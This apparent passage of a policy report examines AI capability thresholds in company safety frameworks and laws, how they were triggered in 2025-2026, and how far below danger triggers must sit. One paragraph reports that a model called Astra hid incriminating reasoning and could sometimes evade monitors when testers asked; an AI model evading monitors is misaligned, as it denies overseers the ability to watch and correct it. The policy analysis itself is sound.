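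| Google DeepMind's framework | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds below them | The company's own governance bodies | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | The European Commission, after the developer notifies it | Tests for serious dangers, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | The developer, with the state attorney general as enforcer | Published safety information and incident reports |

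Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in its ninth version, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that organisations rely on so heavily that the systems could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, an omission that Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

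The threshold for automated research is the most precise. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year from more computing power and better algorithms together, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" this doubling, so the threshold can be met before it happens.

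OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold for the same danger. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a pace of development, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

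The two laws measure computing power, which a developer can count before training ends and can't easily dispute. But computing power is only a proxy for capability. By outside estimates, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT used well under half of the EU's threshold, so the threshold would not have covered the product that made lawmakers rewrite the Act. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later with about a ninth of the computing power.

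The EU AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous. A large developer can therefore loosen its own legal duties by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification. The state can fine violators up to $1 million. Existing company frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

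### How the triggers have fired

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. They included automatic filters (classifiers) meant to block help with dangerous weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic added them because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, although it had not established that the model could.

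That was a sensible way to use uncertain tests, because that summer's laboratory trial would not have triggered a rule that required proof. Anthropic had also prepared, publishing its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them.

The episode also shows how a company can adjust its own requirements. Eight days before the release, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and its change log describes this as a minor revision (Anthropic, 2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company later disclosed a fault in the safeguards, a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap.

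OpenAI's written rules set stricter consequences for its Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own.

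OpenAI had also stopped part of its training for two weeks, mainly in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

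Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that the rating was only provisional in August and that it was specifying the safeguards as it went. But it had published the rule in April 2025 without saying what those safeguards were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI defined many of the requirements only after a model was close to needing them.

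The safeguards appear to have improved. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into fulfilling forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the previous model. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to.

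Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to judge because it depends on a rate of progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support this conclusion, criticising the survey's sample size and framing.

In the public version of its next report, in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its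 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed enough acceleration from current models to meet the threshold on that basis.

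Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic now plans measures such as logging all critical AI development and analysing the logs for signs of sabotage. If it redacts important parts of a risk report on such models, it must also give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy.

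The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its old research threshold. OpenAI is also revising its framework as its models approach the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company learns most about what it will have to give up at a threshold just before reaching it, when it also has the most reason to change the consequences.

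Outside assessors can make this harder to do unnoticed. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar scheme that began in November with four organisations, including METR. But the assessors can't order a company to do anything, and METR had to accept redactions that Anthropic said would keep useful information from other developers.

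### How far below the danger a trigger must be

A trigger helps only if people can complete the response before the technology becomes dangerous. Suppose a capability doubles every d months, and the response takes L months from the time the capability reaches the trigger. During those months the capability doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The trigger must be low enough that the response is in place before capability reaches the level of concern. If the response takes 18 months and capability doubles every seven months, the trigger must be at least about 6 times lower than that level. Seven months is METR's long-run doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The factor rises to about 23 if capability doubles every four months, and to 32 at the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months.

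| Response | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from its first warning about Astra to release | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, from publishing its ASL-3 plans to using them | 7 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| A fairly quick new law | 18 | 6 | 23 | 32 |
| The EU, from ChatGPT's release to duties for general-purpose models | 32 | 24 | 256 | about 470 |

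Companies can respond faster than legislatures, but the first two rows make their task look easier than it was, because both companies had started early. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since at least February 2026, and Anthropic had started planning before it published anything.

Suppose a government worries about models that can complete a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, and needs 18 months to prepare for them. At the latest growth rate, it should set its trigger at models that can complete five-hour tasks. The best model was at about that level in January 2026, so the government should already have started preparing.

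If a government overestimates the doubling time, it will have less time to prepare than it planned. Suppose it wants 18 months and assumes that capability doubles every seven months. It would set its trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If capability turned out to double every four months, the government would have only about ten months to prepare.

Measurement errors require an even larger margin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the measured horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To guard against such an error, the government with 18 months to prepare would need a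 margin of about 74 (32 × 2.3), which would lower its trigger from five hours to a little over two.

L also includes the time before anyone notices that a model has reached the trigger. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between some evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. At the latest growth rate, a capability that reached the trigger just after one test would more than triple before the next test six months later.

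Anthropic has tried to leave a margin, and its first policy included a sixfold buffer, measured by how far the company had scaled up its models. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

The formula also assumes steady growth on a scale where "half as capable" has a clear meaning, which is true of task lengths but not of a threshold such as "significantly helps a novice". Some tests also give no intermediate results. OpenAI's models, for example, went from never completing the UK's hardest test network to completing it every time. In such cases, an early warning has to come from an easier test, because models may still score zero on the hard test one generation before they get full marks.

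### When to act on a mere possibility

A rule with a large margin will often take effect long before anything bad can happen. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done if the rule takes effect too early, compared with too late.

Let p be the chance that a technology arrives early. A government that adopts a rule now risks a needless cost, C, if the technology does not arrive early. If it waits and the technology does arrive early, the late rule causes extra harm, H. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss from waiting is p × H. Acting is better when p × H is larger, which happens when

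p > C / (C + H)

If a late rule does five times as much harm as a needless one, the government should act when the chance of early arrival exceeds one in six, or about 17%, even if it thinks that is unlikely.

For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was an acceleration of 2, and METR's central estimate was 1.9, so the chance that the true figure exceeded the threshold was probably a little under half. A rule that required proof would have delayed action. By the formula, acting was right unless a needless response would have been nearly as bad as a late one.

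Turning the formula round gives the harm that would justify an early rule, as a multiple of C, for the rough ranges estimated earlier.

| Reference class | Chance of early arrival | Harm needed, as a multiple of C |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies that experts discuss | 5–25% | 3 to 19 |
| Software and communications | 10–40% | 1.5 to 9 |
| Military equipment in a major war | 10–60% | 0.7 to 9 |
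| AI test scores since 2022 | 40–85% | 0.2 to 1.5 |

For technologies in general, an early rule makes sense only against serious harm, but for AI test scores it makes sense even if a late rule would be only moderately worse than a needless one. The last row covers only test scores, so it shouldn't be used for every AI danger.

The formula also assumes that the early rule works. If it prevents only half the harm, the one-in-six threshold rises to two in seven, or 29%. An early rule often fits badly because its drafters have to guess how people will use the technology, as the EU's drafters did in 2021.

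Neither C nor H is easy to measure. OpenAI has published some information on C. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the harm these measures prevented, and people who disagree about H will still disagree about when to act.

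### Remedies and their weaknesses

The obvious remedy is to add earlier triggers, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds and OpenAI does with its High level. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research. Early triggers also catch many harmless models, so they are easier to defend when they bring only light duties, such as extra testing and a report to the regulator. If a government had imposed its strictest duties on every model that could do five hours of work, it would have burdened products that millions of people use safely, and developers would have had good grounds to demand a higher threshold.

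Legislators can also shorten the response time by approving powers in advance. If an agency already has the authority to require safeguards and can do so in three months instead of 18, the necessary margin at the latest growth rate falls from 32 to about 1.8. The trigger can then be set much closer to the point of real danger, which reduces false alarms.

Such powers let officials make large decisions without a fresh vote, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Clear conditions and quick court appeals reduce that risk. A more practical weakness is that officials can have the authority to act without knowing what to do. OpenAI had given itself the power to halt development but had not worked out what would allow it to resume. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were already law when they stalled for lack of technical standards. Officials therefore need to approve the details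 of the response in advance too, and preferably rehearse it.

Expiry dates limit the harm a mistaken rule can do. A needless rule that lapses after two years does about a fifth as much harm as one that lasts ten. Suppose lacking a needed rule would do five times as much harm as keeping a needless one for ten years. A ten-year rule is then justified if the chance that it is needed is above one in six, but for a two-year rule the threshold is one in 26. However, a rule can expire just as it becomes needed. The Hague ban on bombing from balloons lapsed just as armies were beginning to want aircraft. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting a rule continue unless they vote to end it, but this makes a bad rule harder to remove.

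A government could instead monitor what people do with a technology. This would have helped with FPV drones and ChatGPT, whose use grew much faster than their underlying capability. It would also help regulators notice changes a company makes after a model's release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the model the developer had tested. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could otherwise discourage outside evaluation. The paper proposes requiring disclosure or new tests when a model's capabilities, behaviour or components change.

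Monitoring comes too late for a harm that happens only once, so it is most useful for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks. It raises privacy problems, and it doesn't cover open models that people run on their own computers. Even inside a company, it may become less reliable as models improve, as OpenAI found with Astra.

Other rules don't depend on capability, such as duties to report serious accidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and liability for negligence. These rules can apply from the first day, so they need no margin. Italy used general privacy law to act against ChatGPT within four months of its release. According to *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024), the US federal government has usually adapted existing statutes to new technologies and added guidance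 and voluntary programmes.

General rules leave open how much protection is enough. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't specify whether a developer should encrypt a model or delay its release, and a court may decide only after an accident. Compensation also means little after a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible. General rules are a good foundation, but preventing the worst harms also requires specific safeguards.

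### The case for waiting

Opponents of early regulation can accept both formulas and still object that a government can wait, learn more and decide later, rather than choose between acting now and never acting. Laws are hard to repeal and companies reorganise around even a bad one, so a premature rule can lock in an inferior design. It may also protect large companies from smaller ones that can't afford lawyers. Since most hyped technologies never reach wide use, a government that waits will also avoid writing many unnecessary rules.

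This argument is strong when the technology develops slowly or the harm is reversible, as it largely was with car exhaust, but weaker when capability doubles every few months. At the latest rate, waiting 3.6 months for better evidence halves whatever margin a government had, and waiting 18 months uses up all of a 32-fold margin.

Waiting also has little value unless somebody is collecting the information. In Anthropic's case, outsiders learned how close the company was to its threshold largely because it gave METR access. A duty to test models and report the results would improve later rules, and would do little harm if it proved needless. If that harm is a fiftieth of the harm the duty would help to prevent, the duty is justified under the formula at a 2% chance of early arrival. A halt in development could do as much harm as it prevents, so it would need a 50% chance.

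A government can therefore adopt different duties at different levels of evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes agreed safeguards now and stricter rules as capabilities grow. OpenAI has an interest in rules that start light, and a company could use a reporting duty as an excuse to postpone all other duties. To prevent this, legislators would have to write the later duties and their triggers into the same law, before companies know which of them will reach the triggers first.
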